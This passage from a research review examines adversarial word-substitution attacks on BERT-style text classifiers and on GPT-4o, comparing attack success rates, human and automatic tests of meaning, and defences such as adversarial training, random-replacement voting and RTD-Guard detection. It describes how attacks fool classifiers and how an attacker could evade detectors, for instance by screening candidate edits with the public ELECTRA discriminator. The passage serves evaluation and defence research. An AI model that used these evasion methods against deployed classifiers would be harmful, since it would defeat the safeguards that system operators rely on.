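For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two has a 5.8% chance, and one with three has a 1.4% chance. In an invented example, 10% of the texts have one replacement, 10% have two and 80% have three. The estimated share of valid texts is 0.1 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 0.058 + 0.8 × 0.014, or about 4%.

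Using the actual numbers of replacements, Hauser and colleagues calculate that the share of successful attacks that preserve meaning is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. They base their claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning on these figures, although nobody rated the complete texts.

The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false, but argue that the estimate is probably too generous to the attacks, because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes, even if each would be acceptable alone.

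The formula could instead underestimate how many texts are fully valid, if good replacements cluster in certain texts. Suppose readers accept 48% of the replacements in half the texts and none in the other half. The overall share is still 24%, but the chance that a text with three replacements is valid rises from 1.4% to 5.5%. The claim that most of these texts change the meaning would still hold after such a correction, but the range of 96% to 99% is uncertain.

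### How robust BERT is

Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than research on attacks suggests. To support this, they raised TextFooler's thresholds and compared every edit with the original text instead of the partly edited text.

| Minimum word cosine | Minimum USE cosine | Success, AG News | Success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.878 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
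| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Hauser and colleagues use looser limits than TFAdjusted. They think a word threshold of 0.9 is too strict because it rejects less similar replacements that their readers accepted. Even under their limits, the attack usually fails.

Weak search is unlikely to explain why word-substitution attacks fail under strict limits, since in the comparisons of search methods, searches that used far more computation barely increased the success rate. There may also be few enough permitted texts to try them all. As a rough example, suppose five words in a 20-word sentence can be replaced, with 2.63 options each. Counting the original words, there are 3.63⁵, or about 630, possible texts. A program could submit all of them to the classifier and check whether any changes the label.

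A stronger objection is that a low success rate may mean the attack has few permitted edits to try, rather than that those edits seldom change the classifier's label. If only a third of MR sentences have a permitted replacement for a word that matters to the classifier, TFAdjusted's 10.6% success rate would mean that it fools the classifier on almost a third of those sentences. *Don't Search for a Search Method* takes the same kind of result as evidence that the models are "very brittle", because picking one of about three very similar words is often enough to change the label. Deciding between these explanations would require measuring success only on texts with at least one permitted edit to an influential word.

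Synonym swaps are only one way to reword a text. Morris and colleagues limit their conclusion to current synonym-substitution attacks and leave open how robust BERT would be to paraphrases that strictly preserve meaning and grammar.

BERT's robustness also depends on whether an attack must preserve a text's meaning or only its correct label. Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 96% of TextFooler's successful texts change the meaning, but participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey still gave the correct label to 86% of TextFooler's reviews. Someone who only wants a negative review to pass as positive doesn't need an exact paraphrase. If only the label has to be preserved, most of TextFooler's texts expose real mistakes by the classifier, and it would be wrong to call BERT robust.

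Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, argue that whether an attack finds an adversarial text is a poor measure of robustness in any case. They distinguish finding one such text from three harder problems: finding the one with the fewest changes, proving that none exists, and counting how many there are. They estimate the count by sampling. Take all the texts that an attacker could make from one review by swapping in permitted words, and let PR be the share of them that the classifier still labels correctly. To estimate PR to within ε with probability 1 − δ, a program needs more than

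(1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ)

random samples. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability, that is 738 samples, however many texts there are in total.

On IMDB, the attack fooled BERT more than 89.7% of the time by changing an average of 4.5 words, yet PR was above 0.9 for more than 90% of the reviews. Adversarial texts therefore exist near most reviews but make up a small share of the possible edits. A classifier like this would seldom fail on random word changes, but an attacker who can search would usually find a failure. This result depends on how well the sets of permitted words preserved meaning, as they were supposed to.

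### Training on adversarial texts

A classifier might learn to resist an attack if its training data includes texts the attack has altered, with their original labels. Jin and colleagues tried this with TextFooler, and BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR rose from 11.5% to 18.7%.

Morris and colleagues could not reproduce the gain. They attacked all 9,595 MR training sentences with each method, producing 7,382 adversarial texts with TextFooler and 825 with TFAdjusted. They added each set to the original training data and trained five classifiers on each version, with different random starting points. Neither set significantly improved robustness to either attack. Adding TFAdjusted's texts slightly raised accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding TextFooler's slightly lowered it.

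The results varied considerably between random starting points and between stages of training. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model on each version of the data and got a better one by chance. A seven-point rise is small enough to make this plausible.

Larger gains are harder to explain this way. *Searching for an Effective Defender* reports that adding adversarial texts to the AG News training data raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 19.1% to 38.6%, with almost no loss on ordinary texts. Hauser and colleagues did a similar experiment on AG News with 103,026 TextFooler texts. The attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 56.2%, which means after-attack accuracy rose from about 14% to 41%.

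Training on more adversarial texts does not always help, however. Hauser and colleagues trained a Yelp classifier on 179,335 of them, and TextFooler's success rate rose from 90.5% to 95.1%. They suspect that the classifier learned less from the Yelp texts because Yelp is easier to attack. Among the adversarial texts used for training, 26% for Yelp differed from the original by only one or two words, compared with 11% for AG News.

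Training on some adversarial texts may also teach the classifier wrong labels. If TextFooler turns a positive review into a negative one, the review is still labelled positive in the training data. A classifier that learns these labels would look more robust in the next test, even though it had become worse at classifying reviews.

### Random replacements and a vote

Hauser and colleagues propose a defence that needs less computation, based on how rare most replacement words are. In the AG News training data, the median word TextFooler removed occurred 736 times, and the median word it inserted occurred 18 times. On Yelp, the medians were 4,240 and 19. A classifier has few examples from which to learn how to treat words this rare.

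During training, their program finds the 40% of words in each text that matter most to the classifier, excluding stop words. It replaces each with a random neighbour in the counter-fitted embeddings whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.5, then trains the classifier on both the original and the altered text. Attacks tend to use replacements with low similarity, so the program favours these by picking each candidate with probability proportional to 1 − cos θ. If a word has two candidates with cosines of 0.9 and 0.6, their weights are 0.1 and 0.4, so the less similar one is picked 80% of the time.

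The defence adds a second step when the classifier is in use. It makes eight copies of each incoming text and randomly replaces 40% of the words in each, again leaving stop words unchanged. It then adds up the classifier's scores for the copies and returns the class with the highest total. An adversarial text depends on a few particular words, and many of the copies will lack some of them.

The table compares TextFooler's success rates under these defences and two kinds of adversarial training. The kind that needs more compute generates new adversarial texts throughout training.

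| Defence | AG News | Yelp | Training time, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 90.5% | 19 minutes |
| TextFooler's texts, collected once | 56.2% | 95.1% | 45 hours |
| New adversarial texts throughout | 34.5% | 59.5% | 160 hours |
| Random replacements | 52.4% | 29.8% | 5.5 hours |
| Random replacements and a vote | 3.9% | 4.4% | 5.5 hours |

Random replacements helped more than adversarial training on Yelp, but Hauser and colleagues had stopped the slower kind of adversarial training early there because it took so much computation. On AG News, random replacements helped less than that slower kind. With the vote, accuracy on ordinary texts fell by less than one percentage point on both datasets.

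The success rates below 5% probably overstate the protection the vote gives. Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler against the classifier without the vote, then applied the vote to the resulting texts. A real attacker would query the complete system and could keep searching for a text that also fools the vote. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this but expect such an attack to remain difficult, because random variation in the answers would make it harder to find the words that affect the classification.

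### Detecting words that seem replaced

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect altered texts before acting on its answer. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with ELECTRA, a language model with two parts. During training, one part replaces some words in a text with plausible alternatives, and the other, the discriminator, learns to identify the replacements. Finding an attacker's edits is a similar task, so Zhu and colleagues use the discriminator without further training.

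RTD-Guard masks the five words that the discriminator rates as most likely to be replacements, then runs the classifier on both the original and masked texts. It flags the original if confidence in the predicted class changes by more than 0.3 (a squared change above 0.09), as in a drop from 0.95 to 0.55. In one news story, TextFooler-style edits had turned "fraud squad chief" into "hoax battalion leiter", and the discriminator identified the inserted words.

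If such detectors depend on unnatural edits, they should do worse on TFAdjusted's texts than on TextFooler's. Zhu and colleagues tested both attacks against BERT. The table gives the AUC for four detectors, first on TextFooler and then on TFAdjusted.

| Detector | Main signal | AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Wording that is improbable under GPT-2 | 0.886 → 0.659 | 0.751 → 0.685 | 0.768 → 0.627 |
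| FGWS | Rare words | 0.842 → 0.729 | 0.873 → 0.784 | 0.876 → 0.823 |
| GradMask | Words that most affect the classifier | 0.964 → 0.937 | 0.960 → 0.959 | 0.979 → 0.982 |
| RTD-Guard | Words that seem replaced | 0.984 → 0.975 | 0.983 → 0.965 | 0.985 → 0.989 |

Detectors that look for improbable wording or rare words depend on clumsy edits. Under stricter limits, the AUC of the perplexity detector on AG News falls from fairly good to not far above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. RTD-Guard loses at most about two points of AUC and does slightly better on Yelp.

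RTD-Guard's steady results do not prove that it can detect natural edits, because none of these tests used only texts that people had judged natural. TFAdjusted still produces phrases such as "Recall Voted", which LanguageTool accepts but the discriminator may flag as odd.

How masking a word changes the classifier's output may also matter more than how unnatural the word is. An attack usually stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the classifier with little confidence in its wrong answer. Masking one of the decisive words can then change the answer back. GradMask uses this effect without looking for unnatural words, and it also remains accurate on TFAdjusted. RTD-Guard needs only two queries and, unlike GradMask, no access to the classifier's internals. When several words are masked, RTD-Guard's discriminator also seems to choose them better than GradMask, which tends to remove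 words that carry the meaning of ordinary texts and so causes false alarms.

TFAdjusted succeeds so rarely that sampling error may affect the comparison. Zhu and colleagues' test data comes from 5,000 attacked Yelp reviews, which would yield only about 260 adversarial texts at the 5.3% success rate that Morris and colleagues found.

False alarms would be a larger problem in practice. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary texts, RTD-Guard detects 96% to 100% of the texts from the two attacks. But if one incoming text in a thousand is adversarial, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each adversarial text it detects.

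The attacks in this test, like those against Hauser and colleagues' vote, were not designed to evade the defence. ELECTRA is public, so an attacker who expected RTD-Guard could run its discriminator during the search and discard any replacement it rates as suspicious. This extra limit would probably lower the attack's success rate, but the remaining texts would be harder for RTD-Guard to detect.

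## Other automatic tests of meaning and naturalness

With TFAdjusted's strict thresholds, readers mostly accept the altered texts, but the attack seldom succeeds. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov think the sentence encoder is at fault, and in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) they replace it with one trained to separate opposites. Other researchers test altered texts for fluency or entailment, combine several measures into one score, or ask a large language model to judge the texts.

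### An encoder made of classifiers

Herel and colleagues' Semantics-Preserving Encoder (SPE) combines seven small fastText classifiers, each of which averages the word vectors of a text and picks a class from the average. Two classify entailment, one identifies grammatical sentences, and one classifies the sentiment of film reviews. The other three classify emotions, Yelp reviews and questions from the programming site Stack Overflow.

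Before choosing a class, classifier k represents a sentence S as a vector e_k(S). SPE averages these vectors:

e(S) = [e₁(S) + e₂(S) + … + e₇(S)] / 7.

An edit passes if the cosine similarity between the old and new averages is above 0.95. Training to predict labels should push "good" and "bad" apart because they indicate different classes. In "This movie is so good", changing "good" to "bad" gives a cosine similarity of 0.90 with USE and 0.63 with SPE, while changing it to "tasty" gives 0.89 and 0.95, respectively.

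Herel and colleagues trained more than 40 classifiers and tested combinations of them on 400 altered texts that people had rated in a study by Morris and colleagues. Adding an eighth classifier to the best seven made the results worse. A classifier could learn to separate formal English from slang, for example, without learning to distinguish opposite meanings.

Averaging the seven vectors can cancel out the changes an edit causes. The classifiers learn separately, so the same entry can stand for different things in different vectors, and an edit may raise it in one and lower it in another. Placing the vectors end to end would prevent this.

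### Real attack success rate

An attack success rate counts texts whose meaning has changed. Herel and colleagues therefore estimate a "real attack success rate", which amounts to

real success rate = success rate × share of successful texts that keep their meaning.

For each attack and dataset, five people with native or near-native English rated up to 100 pairs of texts on a scale from 1 to 4. A pair counted as having the same meaning if its average rating was at least 2.5. On film reviews, TextFooler with USE succeeded 96.4% of the time and 43% of the rated pairs met this threshold, so its real success rate was 0.964 × 0.43, or 41.5%.

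The table gives the success rate of TextFooler with each similarity check, then the real success rate. The targets were classifiers based on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT.

| Dataset | USE | BERTScore | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% → 20.4% | 64.2% → 18.6% | 68.3% → 30.7% |
| Hateful tweets | 69.1% → 27.0% | 65.8% → 37.5% | 65.6% → 45.9% |
| Film reviews | 96.4% → 41.5% | 92.7% → 38.9% | 89.0% → 61.4% |
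| Yelp | 90.5% → 7.2% | 89.8% → 7.2% | 87.4% → 36.7% |

The reported gain of 1.2 to 5.1 times comes from this table, ranging from 45.9/37.5 on hateful tweets to 36.7/7.2 on Yelp. Herel and colleagues write that up to 70% of the texts from existing attacks should be discarded, but their Yelp results imply 92%, which is close to Hauser and colleagues' estimate of about 96% for TextFooler. Even with SPE, 58% of the Yelp texts that fooled the classifier failed.

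The raters had to decide whether two texts had "similar meaning", and this wording may favour edits that leave most words unchanged. They also had instructions to ignore typos and grammar, so the real success rate measures meaning and not naturalness.

Each encoder also had a single threshold. Raising the USE threshold would lower TextFooler's success rate but might increase the share of texts that keep their meaning, so the real success rate, which is the product of the two, could rise. The results for TFAdjusted suggest that the choice of threshold matters. SPE again had the highest real success rate, between 4.5% and 11.8%, compared with 1.5% to 5.7% for BERTScore. It came out ahead because it let more texts through, even though a smaller share of its successful texts kept their meaning on three of the four datasets.

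TFAdjusted with USE succeeded on 0.3% of the film reviews, far below the 10.6% that Morris and colleagues reported. If Herel and colleagues kept the threshold of 0.98, the gap supports the earlier inference that Morris and colleagues had set that threshold for a BERT encoder. However, the two experiments attacked different classifiers.

### Whether SPE shares the target's errors

An encoder made of classifiers can make the same mistakes as the classifier under attack. For example, a harmless synonym may cause the target to classify a positive review as negative. If the synonym also affects SPE's sentiment classifiers, the review's vector moves and SPE rejects the edit. The attack therefore misses valid adversarial texts that exploit errors the classifiers share.

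The risk should be greatest when SPE and the target were trained on the same data, as with Yelp and with the film reviews, where the sentences in SPE's training data come from the same collection. Herel and colleagues do not measure how many valid texts SPE rejects for this reason. SPE's gain was largest on Yelp, so any such losses there were smaller than the benefit of a classifier trained for the task. SPE also helped with tweets, for which it had no matching classifier.

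SPE probably tracks a text's label better than its meaning. A classifier of restaurant reviews has to distinguish "delicious" from "disgusting", but it can treat "Thai" and "Mexican" alike. If none of the seven tasks depends on the difference between two words, swapping one for the other can leave the similarity score almost unchanged. An attack that tries dozens of candidates per word will find some of these swaps, which may explain part of the 58% failure rate on Yelp.

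### Probability as a test of fluency

A language model can score a text for fluency without seeing the original. It estimates the probability of each word given the words before it, and the usual summary of these estimates is perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A lower number means more predictable wording. In an invented example, a model gives the first three words of "The food was good" probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.25. The table shows three possible endings.

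| Last word | Its probability | Perplexity of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.08 | 12.6 |
| bad | 0.02 | 17.8 |
| commendable | 0.00008 | 70.7 |

A perplexity limit of 30 would accept the reversal and reject the synonym. Perplexity measures one part of naturalness but does not measure whether the text has kept its meaning or label. Human raters found the texts from BAE and CLARE readable but often reversed, which fits this pattern.

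Perplexity is also an average over words, so one strange word has little effect on the perplexity of a long text. "Commendable" is 1,000 times less probable than "good" here, which multiplies the perplexity of the four-word sentence by 1,000^(1/4), or 5.6. In a 215-word review, the same drop in probability would raise perplexity by about 3%, ignoring the word's effect on later words.

LBA, a label-only attack by Guo and colleagues, uses GPT-2's perplexity during its search, and the paper also reports perplexity as a measure of text quality. On MR with 50 queries, LBA's average perplexity was 209, compared with 304 to 428 for the other label-only attacks. The comparison favours LBA because LBA optimises all four measures in it: perplexity, USE similarity, grammatical errors and the share of changed words.

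An experiment with the search's settings shows how directly the scores respond to this. Guo and colleagues raised the combined weight of grammar and perplexity from 0.25 to 0.80. Average perplexity fell from 207 to 189, but the share of changed words rose from 12.4% to 15.5%. Nobody rated the two sets of texts, so it is unclear which would have seemed more natural. (As printed, the formula rewards higher perplexity. This is probably a slip, since more weight on fluency lowered it.)

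### Entailment in both directions

If each of two texts follows from the other, they make the same claims, so an entailment classifier can serve as a test of meaning. It receives the original x and the altered text x_adv, then the same pair in reverse order. A program could accept the edit if

min[P(x entails x_adv), P(x_adv entails x)] ≥ τ,

where P is the classifier's confidence and τ is a threshold such as 0.9.

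Take the invented review "The service was slow but friendly".

| Altered text | Original entails it | It entails the original |
|---|---|---|
| The service was friendly but slow | Yes | Yes |
| The service was friendly | Yes | No |
| The service was quick but friendly | No | No |

Only the first version passes. A one-way test would also have accepted the second, which leaves out the complaint. Unlike cosine similarity, an entailment test is meant to detect a reversal of meaning no matter how many words the texts share. Li and colleagues' test of sentence encoders provides some evidence that it can, because an entailment model selected the contradictions and people confirmed nearly all of the ones they checked.

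That check covered only the pairs the model had labelled contradictions with high confidence, so it does not show how many contradictions the model missed or how reliably a model recognises equivalence. Requiring mutual entailment is also stricter than requiring the label to stay the same, since a film review can keep its verdict when a detail changes.

An attack could exploit an entailment check, because the check is a text classifier too. TextFooler succeeded almost every time against BERT on SNLI. Some of its edits changed the correct answer, but the result still suggests that a search with access to an entailment model's scores would find pairs the model wrongly accepts. If the target is also an entailment classifier, it may share errors with the check, as with SPE.

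### BODEGA's combined score

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, object to similarity thresholds altogether. No easy method exists for choosing one that guarantees the correct label, they argue, especially when the task is to judge whether a news item is credible. Their benchmark, BODEGA, therefore requires the classifier to change its answer and uses similarity to grade the result:

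BODEGA score = confusion × semantic score × character score.

Confusion is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model built to compare machine translations with reference translations. Its training included contradictory sentences, so it should penalise an added "not". For longer texts, BODEGA pairs each sentence with the most similarly spelt sentence in the other version and averages the BLEURT scores.

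The character score is

1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer text).

The invented claim "The bridge opened to traffic in 1990." has 37 characters. Changing the year to 1991 takes one edit, so the character score is 1 − 1/37 = 0.97. If the classifier changed its answer and the pair's BLEURT score were 0.90, the BODEGA score would be 1 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.88. But the edit changes the meaning of the claim, and a fact-checking system's correct answer changes with it.

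Przybyła and colleagues use four tasks: detecting strongly partisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. To check the score, they read the 20 highest-scoring texts from each task, all produced by BERT-Attack against a small neural network. Of the 80 texts, 66 (82.5%) kept enough of their meaning to count as successes, but only 23 meant exactly the same as the original.

Eight of the 20 rumours and five of the 20 factual claims had changed too much, but only one of the news articles and none of the propaganda sentences had. A factual claim can depend on a single name or number, while a news article usually repeats its message, so one altered sentence seldom matters. The texts checked were the ones the score rated best, so the failure rate among all successful texts is probably higher.

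### When people reversed the ranking

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a competition at the CLEF conference that used the BODEGA score to rank attacks from six teams. The leaderboard averages scores over 15 settings, which are the four BODEGA tasks and a COVID-19 misinformation task, each with three classifiers.

People then judged 100 successful texts from each team, all from fact-checking with a classifier already trained to resist attacks. A participant and an organiser compared each text with its original and decided whether it preserved the meaning, changed it or made no sense. A third person settled disagreements. The table gives the overall score first, then the results for the setting people judged.

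| Team | BODEGA score, overall | BODEGA score, fact-checking | Success rate | Semantic score | Meaning preserved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.75 | 0.80 | 100% | 0.82 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 0.71 | 0.82 | 100% | 0.84 | 7% |
| TurQUaz | 0.49 | 0.71 | 100% | 0.75 | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.48 | 0.66 | 100% | 0.68 | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.38 | 0.51 | 68% | 0.78 | 96% |
| SINAI | 0.35 | 0.44 | 50% | 0.89 | 99% |

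The human ranking is almost the reverse of the automatic one. In the fact-checking setting, the rank correlation between them is −0.94, where −1 would be an exact reversal.

The two rankings differ partly because the BODEGA score counts failed attacks as zero, while people saw only successful ones. SINAI replaced letters with lookalikes, such as "l" with "1", which left the meaning intact but fooled the classifier only half the time.

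However, the semantic score also agreed poorly with the human results, with a rank correlation of just 0.09, even though both cover only successful texts. It gave the second-highest average to TextTrojaners' texts, produced by BeamAttack, although people found that only 7% of them preserved the meaning.

Multiplying the success rate by the human result gives a version of Herel and colleagues' real success rate. By that measure, MMU_NLP comes first with 65%, followed by TurQUaz with 62% and SINAI with about 50%. OpenFact falls to 11% and TextTrojaners to 7%.

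OpenFact's entry shows how bad edits can get a good automatic score. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an ensemble of attacks. If the first attack fails, a second takes over, according to Przybyła and colleagues. One of the attacks can replace digits as well as words, and the organisers found altered dates and places in the team's texts. Such edits change few characters and evidently lower the BLEURT score only slightly, so they suit a search for small changes that fool the classifier.

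The organisers chose fact-checking because they expected automatic measures to struggle there, so the reversal may not extend to the other tasks. The initial pairs of judges agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52), but that can hardly explain a gap between 7% and 99%. No one rated naturalness, though Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that readers might distrust a message with oddly shaped letters.

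### Rewriting whole sentences

An attack that rewrites a sentence can change its word order and length. The usual word-level checks then don't work, because there may be no single old word to compare with a new one by part of speech or word-vector distance. It also becomes difficult to count changes. Singh and colleagues, for example, calculate the share of changed words by comparing the two texts position by position, which works only if both have the same number of words.

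SCPN, from 2018, is the oldest whole-text attack in BODEGA's experiments. It learned to paraphrase from English sentences machine-translated into Czech and back. It produces several paraphrases and submits them to the classifier, using about 12 queries per text, but does not use the classifier's scores to guide its rewriting. The table gives its results averaged over four classifiers.

| Task | Label changed | Semantic score | Character score | BODEGA score |
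|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 82% | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Propaganda | 54% | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| False claims | 66% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Rumours | 41% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

SCPN often changed the label, but its paraphrases kept little of the original meaning, as measured by BLEURT. The formula also penalizes new wording, whatever it means, through the character score. This score averaged 0.48 on propaganda sentences, so even paraphrases with perfect BLEURT scores would have averaged a total of only 0.48 before failed attacks were counted.

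This makes BODEGA poorly suited to judging paraphrases written by language models. TurQUaz tried Llama 3 and Mistral in three ways: asking a model to paraphrase the text, asking it to pick the words to change, and having one model write adversarial texts while another predicted whether they would work. Przybyła and colleagues report that none of these beat the team's search over character changes. The language models may have written worse adversarial texts, but BODEGA's score would favour the character changes in any case because it rewards unchanged characters. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) also uses this score, so its results are biased towards small edits in the same way.

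*Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks* (Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad, 2019) changes a numerical representation of the text instead of editing the words directly. One network converts an input x into a short list of numbers z meant to capture its meaning. A second network produces a slightly different list z′, and a decoder turns z′ into a new input x′. Training keeps z′ close to z and x′ close to x while pushing the classifier towards a wrong label. The attacker needs full access to the classifier.

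Here the similarity constraint is part of the generator. The method preserves meaning only if nearby points in the learned space have the same meaning, but sentence encoders often place sentences with opposite meanings close together. Training the generator to fool a classifier could also lead it to favour points where this assumption fails.

### Language models as judges

Researchers can ask a large language model the same questions about an altered text that they would ask a person. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o texts that five label-only attacks had edited to fool BERT, and calculated two rates from its answers. The consistency rate is the share of texts to which GPT-4o gave the original label, so it measures label preservation. The fully understood rate is the share that GPT-4o rated as fully understood, which they treat as a sign of fluency.

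The table sets these judgements beside the accuracy of the ten volunteers who labelled texts from the same attacks.

| Attack | MR: label, GPT-4o | MR: label, people | MR: fully understood | IMDB: label, GPT-4o | IMDB: label, people | IMDB: fully understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 60.6% | 62.8% | 28.4% | 61.0% | 64.4% | 32.2% |
| LeapAttack | 65.5% | 67.5% | 33.4% | 88.9% | 86.9% | 32.2% |
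| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% | 34.5% | 88.8% | 88.6% | 46.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4% | 65.2% | 32.8% | 89.3% | 88.3% | 49.8% |
| LBA | 66.2% | 70.4% | 38.0% | 91.9% | 90.6% | 68.0% |

GPT-4o's label results are within about four percentage points of the volunteers' in every row. Both rank HLA as the worst attack on IMDB, and both rank LBA first. GPT-4o matched the volunteers better than the BODEGA score did, but it judged different texts from the ones they saw. Its texts came from attacks limited to 50 queries on MR and 400 on IMDB, while the volunteers' came from attacks limited to 100 and 700. Attacks with more queries usually changed fewer words, so people might have done worse on the texts that GPT-4o judged.

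Similar averages also don't show that GPT-4o and the volunteers agreed about individual texts. Each could have mislabelled a different third of the MR sentences. Having people and GPT-4o label the same texts would show how often they agree.

GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original MR sentences correctly, so even LBA's edits lowered its accuracy by 25 points. Accuracy fell only from 98.4% to between 92% and 95% on Yelp, depending on the attack, and from 89.4% to between 73% and 87% on AG News. A wrong label from GPT-4o may mean that the edit changed the review's verdict, or that GPT-4o made the same mistake as BERT. The volunteers' similar results on MR suggest that many of those edits damaged the verdict.

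The fully understood rate is harder to interpret. LBA had the highest rate on every dataset, but it was only 32.4% on Yelp and 15.5% on AG News. Guo and colleagues give no rate for the original texts, some of which may already have been hard to understand because they were clipped headlines or careless reviews. A reader can also fully understand a text that sounds odd. And a text can keep its label while losing much of its sense. For LeapAttack on IMDB, GPT-4o gave 88.9% of the texts the right label, but the fully understood rate was only 32.2%. The volunteers only labeled the texts, so this measure can't be compared with human ratings of fluency or meaning.

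All these texts came from attacks on BERT that did not use GPT-4o's answers. When Guo and colleagues directly attacked the model they call GPT-4o, its label changed on about half of the Yelp reviews. The attacks replaced between a fifth and a third of the words, so some edits must have changed the reviewer's verdict, but the contrast with the BERT texts is still large. A judge that seems reliable on texts meant to fool another model may fail often when an attack searches for its own errors.

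That situation arises when the judge is part of the attack. Sultana and colleagues' Static Deceptor used Llama 3 as its judge, and the model accepted many rewrites that were only fragments of the original message.
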